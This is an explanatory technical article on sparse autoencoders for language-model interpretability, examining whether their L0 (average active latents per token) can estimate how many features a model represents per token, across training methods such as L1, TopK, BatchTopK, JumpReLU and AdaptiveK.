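# Sparse autoencoder L0 as an estimate of how many features are active per token

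## What L0 counts and what it is taken to measure

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into parts a person can understand. An SAE often has tens of thousands of these parts or more, but it uses only a few for each token, which is the word or word fragment that the model processes at one position. L0 is the average number of parts used per token. Papers on SAEs routinely report it, mostly to show how sparse a given SAE is. L0 could also be read as an estimate of how many distinct properties the language model itself has active at each token. Whether it supports that reading depends first on what the model's activity is made of.

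### Activations as sums of features

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, which each layer updates. The list at a given layer is the token's activation vector, $x$, with $d$ entries. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model still used in many interpretability experiments, $d$ is 768. A single entry rarely has a clear meaning in large language models, so researchers usually assume that meaning lies in directions, each of which combines many entries.

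The token "Canada" is a convenient example, which comes from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*. The activation at that token might be a sum of one vector for "country", one for "North America", one for "starts with C" and one for "noun". Each of these properties is a feature, meaning something that the language model itself represents. In general form,

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i v_i ,$$

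where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $s_i$ is how strongly the feature is present, and $m$ is the number of features the model has in total. On any given token nearly all the $s_i$ are zero. This is the linear representation hypothesis, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set it out in these terms. Only the last step is linear. Whether a text is about a country may be a very complicated function of the words; the claim is that once the model has worked it out, it records the answer by adding a vector.

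A model surely has more properties worth recording than dimensions to record them in. Elhage and colleagues proposed that models handle this through superposition, in which feature directions are almost, rather than exactly, at right angles to each other. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for far more than $d$ such directions. They demonstrated the effect by training tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always on, a network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly off, it began to store the extra ones too, in directions that overlapped.

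Because features overlap in superposition, when one is active, others look slightly active too. This interference stays small only while few features are active together, so the number active at once is central to the theory.

### The sparse autoencoder and its L0

An SAE is an attempt to run the sum backwards, from $x$ to the short list of features that produced it, without knowing the directions in advance. It has two steps. The encoder computes a vector $a$ of $h$ numbers, with $h$ usually much larger than $d$:

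$$a = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right).$$

The decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The entries of $a$ are the latents, and $h$ is the dictionary size. The function $\sigma$ sets many of the latents to exactly zero; the simplest choice, ReLU, does so to every negative value. Each latent owns one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction, and contributes that direction to $\hat{x}$ in proportion to its value. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ come out of training, which minimizes

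$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(a).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes a baseline design in which $S(a)$ is the sum of the absolute values of the latents. Other designs drop the penalty and directly limit the number of active latents.

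L0 for one token is the number of latents that are not zero, and the L0 of an SAE is the average of that number over a body of text:

$$L_0(x) = \#\{\, j : a_j(x) \neq 0 \,\}, \qquad L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[L_0(x)\right].$$

Gao and colleagues compared several designs at an L0 of 128. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, an L0 of 128 means that more than 99 percent of the latents are zero on an average token.

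L0 counts a latent with a value of 0.01 the same as one with a value of 10. An average L0 of 50 could come from 50 latents on every token, or from 10 on most tokens and several hundred on a few. The formula also doesn't include the features $v_i$. L0 describes an SAE run on some text, and two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model can have very different L0s. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that earlier work used "feature" both for the hidden units of the SAE and for the concepts those units might capture, which makes it easy to go from "this SAE has 50 active features" to "the model has 50 active features" without noticing that the claim has changed.

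### Four counts that are easy to confuse

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Of the four numbers, this is the easiest to obtain, since it only requires running the SAE and counting the active latents.

The number of features active on a token is the count of non-zero $s_i$ in the sum for $x$. In synthetic data, the experimenter decides which features are active, so the average count is known exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this average the true L0. One of their test sets has five features, each present with probability 0.4, which gives a true L0 of two. No list of active features exists for a real model. Superposition also means that measuring along the direction of an absent feature gives a small non-zero reading, so "active" needs a cut-off, and the count depends on that cut-off.

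Some features may be present in the activation without affecting the model's predictions. The number that do affect them is a third quantity, which L0 does not measure, since the training loss above refers only to reconstructing $x$. Gao and colleagues ran a related experiment on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They removed active latents one at a time and recorded the change in the scores for every possible next token, over a span of 16 positions. The effect of a typical latent was spread over the equivalent of 10 to 14 percent of those scores, compared with about 60 percent when they removed a single channel of the raw activation. This experiment measures how widely each latent's influence spreads, but not how many of the latents on a token have a meaningful influence. Counting those would require a separate cut-off for how large an effect must be.

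Then there is capacity, the largest number of features a model could keep active at once and still tell apart. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how this depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose a later part of the model reads feature $i$ by projecting $x$ onto the direction $v_i$, taken to have length one. The reading is

$$\langle v_i, x \rangle = s_i + \sum_{j \neq i} s_j \langle v_i, v_j \rangle ,$$

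that is, the right answer plus interference from whatever else is active. If at most $k$ features are active, none stronger than 1, and no two directions overlap by more than $\mu$, the interference is at most $k\mu$. To keep it below a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the overlaps must be below $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions meet that demand once $d$ is around $k^2 \log m / \varepsilon^2$. Garg and colleagues also proved that no cleverer arrangement does much better so long as the readout is linear, even when the model reads a feature along a different direction from the one it writes: $d$ must be at least of order $\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{m}{k}$. With an unrestricted readout, classical results on compressed sensing bring the requirement down to about $k \log \frac{m}{k}$. Doubling the number of features active at once therefore costs roughly four times the dimensions in the linear case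 and about twice in the other.

These results describe how capacity scales, but they contain unspecified constants, so substituting 768 does not give a number for GPT-2 small. They also cover the worst case, in which any combination of $k$ features might occur together, while L0 is an average over ordinary text and may be far below that limit. People confuse the maximum with the average partly because the same letter is used for both. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), $K$ is the maximum number of features that any input needs. In an SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents, $k$ is the number it uses on every token, whether or not the token needs them all. A maximum and an average are equal only if the count never varies. Peng and colleagues assume this as a simplification in one of their theorems, but it is hard to believe of real text.

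The same confusion sometimes extends to the total number of features, $m$. In the comments under a LessWrong post, *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a reader asked what the right L0 could be if a model has nearly infinitely many features, then realized that the question was about dictionary size. The reply was that, however many features exist, one can hope that only a small number are active on any given input. The bounds above are consistent with this, since they depend on $m$ only through its logarithm but on the square of $k$.

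### When L0 would equal the feature count

L0 would equal the average number of active features per token if every feature that is ever active had exactly one latent, that latent were non-zero on exactly the tokens where the feature is present, and no latent were non-zero for any other reason. The number of non-zero latents would then match the number of active features on every token.

An SAE can satisfy all three, at least in theory. For synthetic data whose feature directions are exactly at right angles, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso construct an SAE with the true directions as the rows of its encoder and the columns of its decoder, and every offset set to zero. Each latent then equals $s_i$, and L0 is the true L0. If the directions overlap, as superposition requires, the same encoder picks up interference, so latents for absent features rise above zero and L0 comes out too high. An offset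 or a threshold can remove these small values, but it may also remove features that are weakly present.

The token "Canada" shows how the conditions can fail. Suppose only the four features listed earlier are active, so the right count is four. An SAE with no latent for "North America" has at most three correct latents to use, and the missing vector ends up in the reconstruction error. An SAE that uses two latents for "noun" has an L0 of five. An SAE might also have a single latent for the token "Canada" whose decoder direction combines all four vectors in the right proportions. It would reconstruct the activation perfectly with an L0 of one. The literature on absorption and splitting mostly covers milder versions of this case.

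Errors can also cancel. If an SAE leaves out "North America" and duplicates "noun", the count is four again. A correct L0 is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the correct features, and errors have many more chances to cancel over thousands of tokens than in one example.

The reverse can happen too, with the count right and the directions off. Peng and colleagues discuss pairs in which one feature implies another, as "Canada" implies "country". Write $p$ for the general feature and $c$ for the specific one. For any $\lambda \geq 0$ (here just a number, unrelated to the training penalty),

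$$s_p v_p + s_c v_c = (s_p + \lambda s_c)\, v_p + s_c\, (v_c - \lambda v_p).$$

The right-hand side uses a different direction for the specific feature and gives the same activation. Since $s_c$ is positive only when $s_p$ is, both coefficients on the right are non-zero on exactly the same tokens as before. An SAE could therefore learn either description with the same reconstruction error and the same L0. So the number of active features might be well defined even where the features' directions are not.

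One latent per feature also assumes that a feature is a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work on circular representations of some concepts (an early version is *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, 2024). A circle needs at least two dimensions. An SAE could represent it with two latents or with a dozen spaced around the circle, and it is unclear what the right count would be.

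### Three views of the number

In the oldest view, L0 is a setting that researchers choose. More active latents improve the reconstruction but make the description harder to read, so researchers plot reconstruction quality against L0 and pick a point on the curve. Gao and colleagues largely work this way, but they warn that the curve loses its meaning at the extremes, and they also judge their SAEs by other tests.

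Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hold that the data determine a correct L0, and that an SAE trained at any other value learns the wrong features. Another LessWrong post, *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, states more bluntly that the only valid choice is the true L0 of the underlying distribution. Peng and colleagues supply a theoretical basis by proving that, under stated assumptions, a model's activations have a unique efficient description in terms of features. However, their experiments are on embedding models, which turn whole texts into single vectors, and they leave the token-by-token activations of ordinary language models to later work.

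The remaining view is that no single correct number exists. Elhage and colleagues could not settle on a definition of a feature, and noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features. The number of active features would then depend on the same choice. Peng and colleagues disagree with this view but concede that there is good reason for doubt, since SAEs that differ only in their random initialization learn different latents.

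## How training sets the number of active latents

Training an SAE requires a rule that turns most latents off. The encoder first computes a score for each latent, and nearly every rule in use amounts to a cut-off on these scores. Latents with scores above the cut-off stay on, and the rest become zero. The rules differ in how the cut-off is set, which determines how much we can learn about the language model from L0.

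### The L1 penalty

The baseline design keeps every positive score and penalizes the sum of the latents' values, with strength $\lambda$. This is called the L1 penalty. Researchers would rather penalize the number of active latents directly, but a tiny change in a latent's value usually leaves that number unchanged, so training has no slope to follow. They use the sum because it provides one.

The effect is easiest to see for one feature of strength $s$ and one latent with exactly the right direction, scaled to length one, where nothing else overlaps. Training then picks the latent's value $a$ to minimize $(s-a)^2 + \lambda a$, and the answer is

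$$a = \max\left(0,\; s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

Features weaker than $\lambda/2$ get an activation of zero, so $\lambda$ sets the cut-off. Stronger features stay active, but their activations are too small by $\lambda/2$, an effect known as shrinkage.

Suppose a token has four such features, with strengths 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1. For the same activation, the SAE has four active latents with $\lambda = 0.1$, three with $\lambda = 0.4$, and two with $\lambda = 1.2$. However, the count stays at three for every $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 1, because no strength lies between 0.1 and 0.5. We could therefore learn something about the model from an L1 count if there were a clear gap between features that are present and faint readings of features that are absent. This reasoning depends on the SAE already having the right directions and on those directions not overlapping, and training guarantees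 neither.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network that represents 32 synthetic features in 8 dimensions. Each feature was present with probability 0.05, giving an average of 1.6 active features per input. As the L1 coefficient rose from 0.003 to 0.1, L0 fell from 14.68 to 4.42, staying well above the true number throughout. Feature strengths were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the data had no gap where the cut-off could fall. This is one independent researcher's work on a very small network, and L0 may be more accurate on real activations.

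The coefficient also isn't comparable across models. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, used coefficients between 0.6 and 4 for their baseline SAEs on the small Pythia models, and between 0.012 and 0.06 on Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Phi models. Researchers usually try several values and measure the resulting L0. To compare designs at the same L0, Gao and colleagues had to interpolate between training runs for every design except TopK.

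Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by fixing the set of active latents on each token and searching for the values that gave the best reconstruction. In L1-trained SAEs, these values were larger on average than the encoder's. When Bal repeated the test on the toy network at an L0 of about 4, the values rose by 22.5 percent on average and the reconstruction error fell by 91.2 percent. Shrinkage doesn't change L0 directly, but a penalty strong enough to turn off weak latents also distorts the strong ones, so lowering L0 this way makes reconstruction worse. Gao and colleagues found that it is sometimes better to train with a weak penalty and then drop the latents with the smallest values than to train with a penalty that gives the same L0. An SAE pruned this way has a lower L0 in use than it had during training.

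### TopK

Gao and colleagues removed the penalty and set the number of active latents directly, using a rule Makhzani and Frey proposed in 2013. The table gives made-up scores for two tokens in an SAE with six latents.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Latent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 3.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Token B | 2.6 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

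Take token A with $k = 2$. The encoder computes the six scores, keeps the two largest (3.1 and 1.7) and sets the other four to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat{x} = 3.1\, d_1 + 1.7\, d_3 + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$. The loss is the reconstruction error, with no penalty term. Training adjusts the weights of latents 1 and 3 to reduce that error. The other four latents had no part in $\hat{x}$, so a small change to any of them would make no difference, and they learn nothing from this token.

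With $k = 3$, latent 5 also stays on. It adds $0.9\, d_5$ to the reconstruction and receives its share of the correction. The token's L0 is three instead of two. We can't tell from the scores which count is right, because the 0.9 could come from a feature that is weakly present or from interference by the two stronger ones.

Token B has four high scores, and with $k = 2$ the rule drops two of them, 2.0 and 1.8, even though both are larger than the 1.7 it keeps on token A. Both tokens have an L0 of two. Likewise, a TopK SAE with $k = 64$ has an L0 of about 64 regardless of what the language model does or how hard the token is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses $k = 64$ by default on ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. The largest has a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, but their SAEs have the same L0. Gao and colleagues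 consider using exactly $k$ latents per token "likely suboptimal" and would prefer to constrain only the average.

The choice of $k$ also shapes what the latents become. A $k$ that is too small pushes an SAE to blend correlated features into single latents. Gao and colleagues took SAEs trained at one $k$ and ran them at others. Reconstruction kept improving slightly beyond the training value and then became substantially worse. Training never fitted the latents that just miss the cut to work together with the first $k$, so raising $k$ afterwards does not reveal a reserve of further features. Adding a second loss term at $4k$ removed the problem, and the resulting SAEs worked over a wide range of counts, so the user chooses their L0 after training.

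Even when the number of active latents is fixed, they can be of very different kinds. In the middle layers of many models, a few unusually large entries in the activations put most of the variation along a single direction (97 percent in GPT-2). Delisle and Tan point out that a TopK SAE can reconstruct this component with one latent that points along that direction, or with several that point partly along it and whose components in other directions cancel. The loss is the same either way, provided $k$ is large enough to allow the extra latents. They found that SAEs with different random initializations used different sets of latents to reconstruct the component.

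Adding a penalty on the latents' values to a TopK autoencoder trained on GPT-2 barely changed mean L0, which went from 64.00 to 63.47, or the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction. But the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in another training run rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. The dictionaries trained with and without the penalty both had an L0 of about 64, so L0 can't show which one is closer to the model's features.

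The realised count can fall below $k$ because implementations usually set negative scores to zero after the selection. A token with fewer than $k$ positive scores then has fewer than $k$ active latents. Token A has five positive scores, so its L0 would be five at $k = 6$. This is rare for reasonable values of $k$. Gao and colleagues found that the $k$ largest scores are almost always positive, and Bal's toy SAEs had an L0 of 4.00 at $k = 4$ and 12.92 at $k = 13$. Yao and colleagues saw larger shortfalls on Pythia-160M, where the sampled texts used exactly $k$ latents for values from 20 to 320 but often fewer at 640. Such a shortfall is only weak evidence that the model has fewer than $k$ features active, because whether a score is positive depends on encoder weights learned in the same training run.

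### Dead latents and the auxiliary loss

Training does not adjust a latent that never makes the top $k$, so it has little chance of ever becoming active. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of the latents in their SAEs died.

They used two remedies. One is to start each latent with its encoder weights pointing in the same direction as its decoder direction. The other is an auxiliary loss, which gives dead latents something to learn from. After the ordinary reconstruction, training takes what is left over, $e = x - \hat{x}$, selects the dead latents with the highest scores (typically 512 of them), and uses those alone to build an approximation $\hat{e}$. The full loss becomes

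$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. The dead latents thus learn to represent whatever the live ones miss, until some of them score high enough to be selected in the normal way. This adds about 10 percent to the cost of training, and in the largest SAE, with 16 million latents, only 7 percent were dead at the end.

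The extra latents are not used to compute $\hat{x}$, so they don't count toward L0. Dead latents don't lower the L0 of a TopK SAE either, because TopK selects its $k$ latents from the live ones. Dead latents do matter when comparing L0 with the dictionary size. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive, so its effective dictionary was about a third of its stated size.

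### BatchTopK

BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in 2024, applies the selection to a whole batch of tokens. With $N$ tokens in the batch, it keeps the $N \times k$ largest scores, whichever tokens they belong to. For tokens A and B and $k = 2$, it keeps the four largest of the twelve scores: 3.1, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.0. Token A then has one active latent and token B has three, so the average is still two. The average can also be a fraction, since keeping five scores gives 2.5, with one active latent on token A and four on token B.

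The count for a token now depends on the other tokens in the batch. If a second copy of token A replaced token B, the four largest scores would be two 3.1s and two 1.7s, and token A would have two active latents instead of one. This effect is small in a real batch of thousands of tokens, but it is a problem when running the SAE on a single sentence.

The remedy is to replace the selection with one fixed cut-off after training. In the example with $k = 2$, any value between 1.8 and 2.0 selects the same four latents. The cut-off varies a little between batches, so one takes a typical value. A token's count then depends only on its own scores, and L0 must be measured. It will be close to $k$ on text that resembles the training data but may differ on other text. That variation, like the differences between tokens, comes from the activations, but the choice of $k$ still sets the overall level.

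### JumpReLU

JumpReLU SAEs have cut-offs from the start, one for each latent, and learn them during training. Latent $j$ has a threshold $\theta_j$. If its score $z_j$ is above the threshold it keeps the full score, and otherwise it is zero:

$$a_j = \begin{cases} z_j & \text{if } z_j > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The loss usually penalizes L0 directly by adding $\lambda$ times the number of active latents to the reconstruction error. This count changes in jumps and has no usable gradient, so training uses an approximate gradient instead.

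In the simple case of one feature and one perfectly aligned latent, turning the latent on removes an error of $s^2$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda$. This lowers the loss when $s$ is greater than $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and there is no reason to shrink the latent's value. For the token with strengths 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1, every $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.25 gives a count of three. As with L1, the count depends on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$, so it is informative only if it holds steady as $\lambda$ changes. In some toy data, JumpReLU SAEs have settled near the true L0.

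Gao and colleagues note that a TopK SAE without the encoder offset $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a JumpReLU SAE whose threshold changes on every token so that exactly $k$ latents are active. In BatchTopK, the threshold changes only between batches. In JumpReLU, the threshold is the same for every token but can differ between latents, which helps if some features naturally have smaller values than others. With a single threshold for all latents, an important feature whose value is always small may never be counted.

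### Mutual Choice and Feature Choice

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, treats these rules as ways of allocating a fixed number of activations in each batch, where each activation pairs one token with one latent. TopK gives every token the same number of activations. Mutual Choice allocates them to the token-latent pairs with the highest scores in the batch, and Ayonrinde calls BatchTopK "closely analogous" to it. Feature Choice makes each latent active on the $m$ tokens where its score is highest.

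With a quota of one, Feature Choice activates each latent only on the token where it scores higher. Latents 1 and 3 score higher on token A, and latents 2, 4, 5 and 6 score higher on token B, so two latents are active on A and four on B. BatchTopK with $k = 3$ gives the same counts but selects different latents. Under Feature Choice, latent 6 is active on token B with a score of only 0.4, while latent 1 is off there despite a score of 2.6, the second highest in the batch.

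Equal quotas worked badly because some latents are useful far more often than others. Ayonrinde found that how often latents were active in Gao and colleagues' published SAEs followed a Zipf curve, on which a latent's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Quotas that follow this curve recovered over 10 percent more of the language model's performance than equal ones. However, these quotas impose a curve taken from TopK SAEs on the Feature Choice SAE, so finding the same distribution there is not independent evidence about how often the model's features occur.

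In experiments on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, Mutual Choice and Feature Choice SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than TopK or L1 SAEs did at the same average L0, though Ayonrinde did not tune the settings extensively. The Mutual Choice SAEs had an additional auxiliary loss that helps latents that are rarely active but not yet dead. Feature Choice, which Ayonrinde used to fine-tune SAEs already trained with Mutual Choice, left no dead latents even with 34 million latents, because every latent must be active somewhere in each batch. A latent must therefore be active even in batches where nothing matches it, which adds to L0 without adding a feature.

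Ayonrinde also chose the budget for active latents, setting it at 0.8 percent of the dictionary, and varied the dictionary size from 4 to 32 times the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. If the percentage applies to each token on average, L0 rose from about 25 in the smallest SAE to about 197 in the largest, on the same activations.

No one prescribed how the SAE would spread this budget across tokens. Most tokens had counts near a common value, but a separate, lower peak appeared at about 10 latents. This peak came from the marker that opens every text. The activation at that marker is identical each time, so it is very easy to learn, and Ayonrinde notes that an ideal SAE would use a single latent for it. The low count therefore reflects a real difference in the activations, since this position needs less description. But the count of 10 doesn't measure how many features the model has active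 there, because either one latent or ten can perfectly reconstruct a vector that never changes.

Similar doubts apply to ordinary tokens. Under a shared budget, more latents go to tokens that are hard to reconstruct, because that is where they reduce the error most. A token may be hard because many features are active at once, or because it involves one rare concept that the dictionary has no latent for, so that several ill-fitting latents have to approximate it. The length of the activation vector also matters. Without offsets, doubling an activation's length doubles every score, so more latents pass a fixed cut-off even though the features are present in the same proportions. Ayonrinde removed this effect by scaling all activations to the same length before training, but SAEs trained on raw activations are still exposed to it. Variation in L0 under Mutual Choice can therefore be attributed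 to the number of active features only after ruling out missing latents and differences in activation length.

### AdaptiveK

AdaptiveK, the design that Yao and colleagues propose, picks a separate $k$ for each input before the selection takes place. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate 250,000 passages for complexity on a scale from 0 to 10, taking account of vocabulary, sentence structure, density of ideas and three other aspects. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's entries, to predict the rating from the activation at the passage's last token. The predicted rating $c$ sets the number of latents:

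$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max} - k_{\min}}{1 + \exp\left(-s\left(\frac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}} - \frac{1}{2}\right)\right)} .$$

The curve is S-shaped, and $s$ (here not a feature's strength) controls its steepness. The standard settings are $k_{\min} = 20$, $k_{\max} = 320$ and $s = 6$, so a passage with a predicted rating of 5.39 gets 187 latents and one with 9.19 gets 298. The second passage, an example from the paper, had only 242 active latents because, as in TopK, the realised count can fall short of the number assigned. Training fits the probe first, then the SAE with the probe frozen, and finally adjusts both together.

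Yao and colleagues report that, on eight language models, their design reconstructs activations better than seven earlier ones at comparable L0. All the SAEs trained on the same 250,000 activations, one per passage, which made the comparison fair. That is far less than the 500 million tokens common in the field, though, and the ranking may change with more data. The design mainly varies $k$ between passages. When they applied it at different positions in the text on Gemma-2-9B, $k$ was 267 at the tenth token and between 282 and 290 from the hundredth onwards.

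The number of active latents follows the designers' settings closely. On Gemma-2-2B, the average was 214 with the standard settings. Raising $k_{\max}$ to 480 increased it to 313, and raising it to 640 increased it to 415. Reconstruction improved slightly each time, as expected with more latents. Changing only the steepness of the S-shaped curve moved the average between 188 and 232, while the share of variance the SAE explained stayed between 0.738 and 0.743. Replacing that curve with an exponential one lowered the average to 144 and the explained variance from 0.80 to 0.78. If one count suited the activations best, reconstruction should get noticeably worse as the average moved away from it, and these tests don't show that.

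The probe's predictions correlated with GPT-4.1-mini's ratings at 0.72 on Pythia-70M and at up to 0.81 on Gemma-2-2B, so these models' activations do carry information about how complicated a text is. But the formula assumes rather than tests that more complicated text has more active features. Since $k$ rises with $c$ by construction, a plot of $k$ against complexity will slope upwards whether or not the model has more features active. An SAE that received the same $k$ values in shuffled order would be a useful control. If it reconstructed just as well, that would suggest that matching $k$ to complexity doesn't improve reconstruction.

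## What published autoencoders report at different dictionary sizes

L0 depends heavily on training settings, so a published value means little without the dictionary size and reconstruction quality. The table below lists these figures for four large projects and two sets of experiments on smaller dictionaries.

The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI has 16 million latents and reconstructs activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes three SAEs trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) includes more than 2,000 SAEs for the open Gemma 2 models, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) extends the project to Gemma 3. The table includes only one SAE from the first suite, the one used in the online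 demo linked from its model card. The smaller dictionaries come from *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) and *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025).

| Source | Model and layer | Dictionary size | L0 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million | equal to $k$ | GPT-4 predicts text as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute |
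| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 1,048,576 | under 300 | at least 65% of variance explained |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 4,194,304 | under 300 | at least 65% of variance explained |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 33,554,432 | under 300 | at least 65% of variance explained |
| Google | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | about 16,000 | 71 | — |
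| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes, four layers each | about 16,000 to 1 million | targets of 10, 50 and 150 | better with more latents and higher L0 |
| *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | 32, 64 and 128 | — |
| *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 4,096 | 19 and 38 | squared error of 3.34 and 2.62 |
| *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 19 and 38 | squared error of 2.95 and 2.30 |
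| *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | 19 and 36 | squared error of 2.69 and 2.15 |

The last column mixes several measures, so its entries are comparable only within one source. A dash marks rows that give L0 alone.

Researchers chose many of these L0s in advance. McDougall and colleagues used the same targets for models with 270 million parameters and models with 27 billion, a hundredfold difference. Their SAEs use JumpReLU, which would normally let L0 settle wherever the penalty leaves it, but they trained with a penalty that pulls the count towards a target $L^*$:

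$$\lambda \cdot \frac{2}{L^*}\left(L_0(x) - L^*\right)^2 .$$

This penalty is the same for using ten latents too few as for using ten too many. It applies to each token's count, so it also discourages variation between tokens. We therefore can't use these SAEs to determine whether the larger Gemma models have more features active than the smaller ones.

Like the SAEs Gao and colleagues trained with a second loss term, the SAE in the main experiment of *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* lets the user choose L0, in this case up to 128. This one SAE matched or beat TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs that were each trained separately for one sparsity level.

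Two SAEs with the same L0 can also differ in the kinds of latents that are active. Gao and colleagues examined the most frequently active latents in a range of GPT-2 small SAEs. The top two tracked how early or late a token comes in the text and were active on about 40 and 35 percent of tokens. The third, a latent for the first position, was active on about 30 percent of tokens, mostly at low values that the researchers attributed to interference. Some frequent latents had a partner with almost exactly the opposite decoder direction, apparently to cancel spurious activations. When both are active for that reason, L0 rises by two even though no feature is present.

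McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty against frequent latents, and a strong version of it eliminated every latent active on more than 10 percent of tokens. But some plausible features, such as "noun", are surely present on more tokens than that, so an SAE trained this way has to spread such a feature over several latents or leave part of it out.

### The same k in a larger dictionary

How L0 changes with dictionary size depends on what researchers hold fixed. In a TopK SAE they usually fix $k$, so L0 stays the same and only the reconstruction error can change. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-4 with different dictionary sizes $n$ and different values of $k$, and found that the error fits the formula

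$$L(n,k) = \exp\left(-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \,\ln n\right) + \exp\left(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k\right).$$

Here $L$ is the squared error divided by the squared error from always predicting the average activation, so 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than predicting the average. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second depends only on $k$, so adding latents does not reduce it.

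With $k = 32$ and 131,072 latents, the two terms are 0.220 and 0.199, for an error of 0.419. An SAE with eight times as many latents has the same L0 of 32, but its first term is 0.157 and its error is 0.356.

The larger dictionary has lower error with the same number of active latents because each is chosen from a longer list. It takes about 426 bits to specify which 32 of 131,072 latents are active, and about 522 bits for 32 of 1,048,576. Gao and colleagues give a general warning that comparing errors across dictionary sizes is unfair to the smaller ones.

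Fixing $k$ can also hide differences in the activations. At $k = 32$, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Within a text, later tokens were harder to reconstruct, and Gao and colleagues suspect that their activations contain more features. If they are right, the extra features would raise a TopK SAE's error but not its L0. However, rarer features or more noise at later positions would also raise the error, so higher error isn't enough to confirm that there are more features.

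### The same sparsity coefficient in a larger dictionary

L1 and JumpReLU SAEs don't fix the number of active latents, so L0 can rise or fall when the dictionary grows and the coefficient $\lambda$ stays the same. Suppose the token "Canada" has its four features at right angles, each contributing 1 to the squared length of the activation, and a JumpReLU penalty adds 0.2 to the loss per active latent. An SAE with latents for only three of the features has an L0 of three and a loss of 1.6 (an error of 1 plus a penalty of 0.6). Adding a latent for the fourth feature, "North America", raises L0 to four and lowers the loss to 0.8. If the added latent instead combines all four features in the right proportions, L0 falls to one and the loss to 0.2. A larger dictionary has room for both kinds of latent, and the net effect on L0 depends on the mix.

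The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs are the closest published test of how L0 changes with dictionary size. Templeton and colleagues used an L1 coefficient of 5 for all three, but report only that L0 was below 300 for each. They add that larger dictionaries had lower training losses, and that dictionaries with lower losses tended to have a better L0, presumably meaning a lower one. This is weak evidence that L0 fell as the dictionary grew, but the bound doesn't rule out a rise.

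The number of live latents also grew more slowly than dictionary size. The share of dead latents rose from about 2 percent in the smallest SAE to 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, so the largest SAE was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents.

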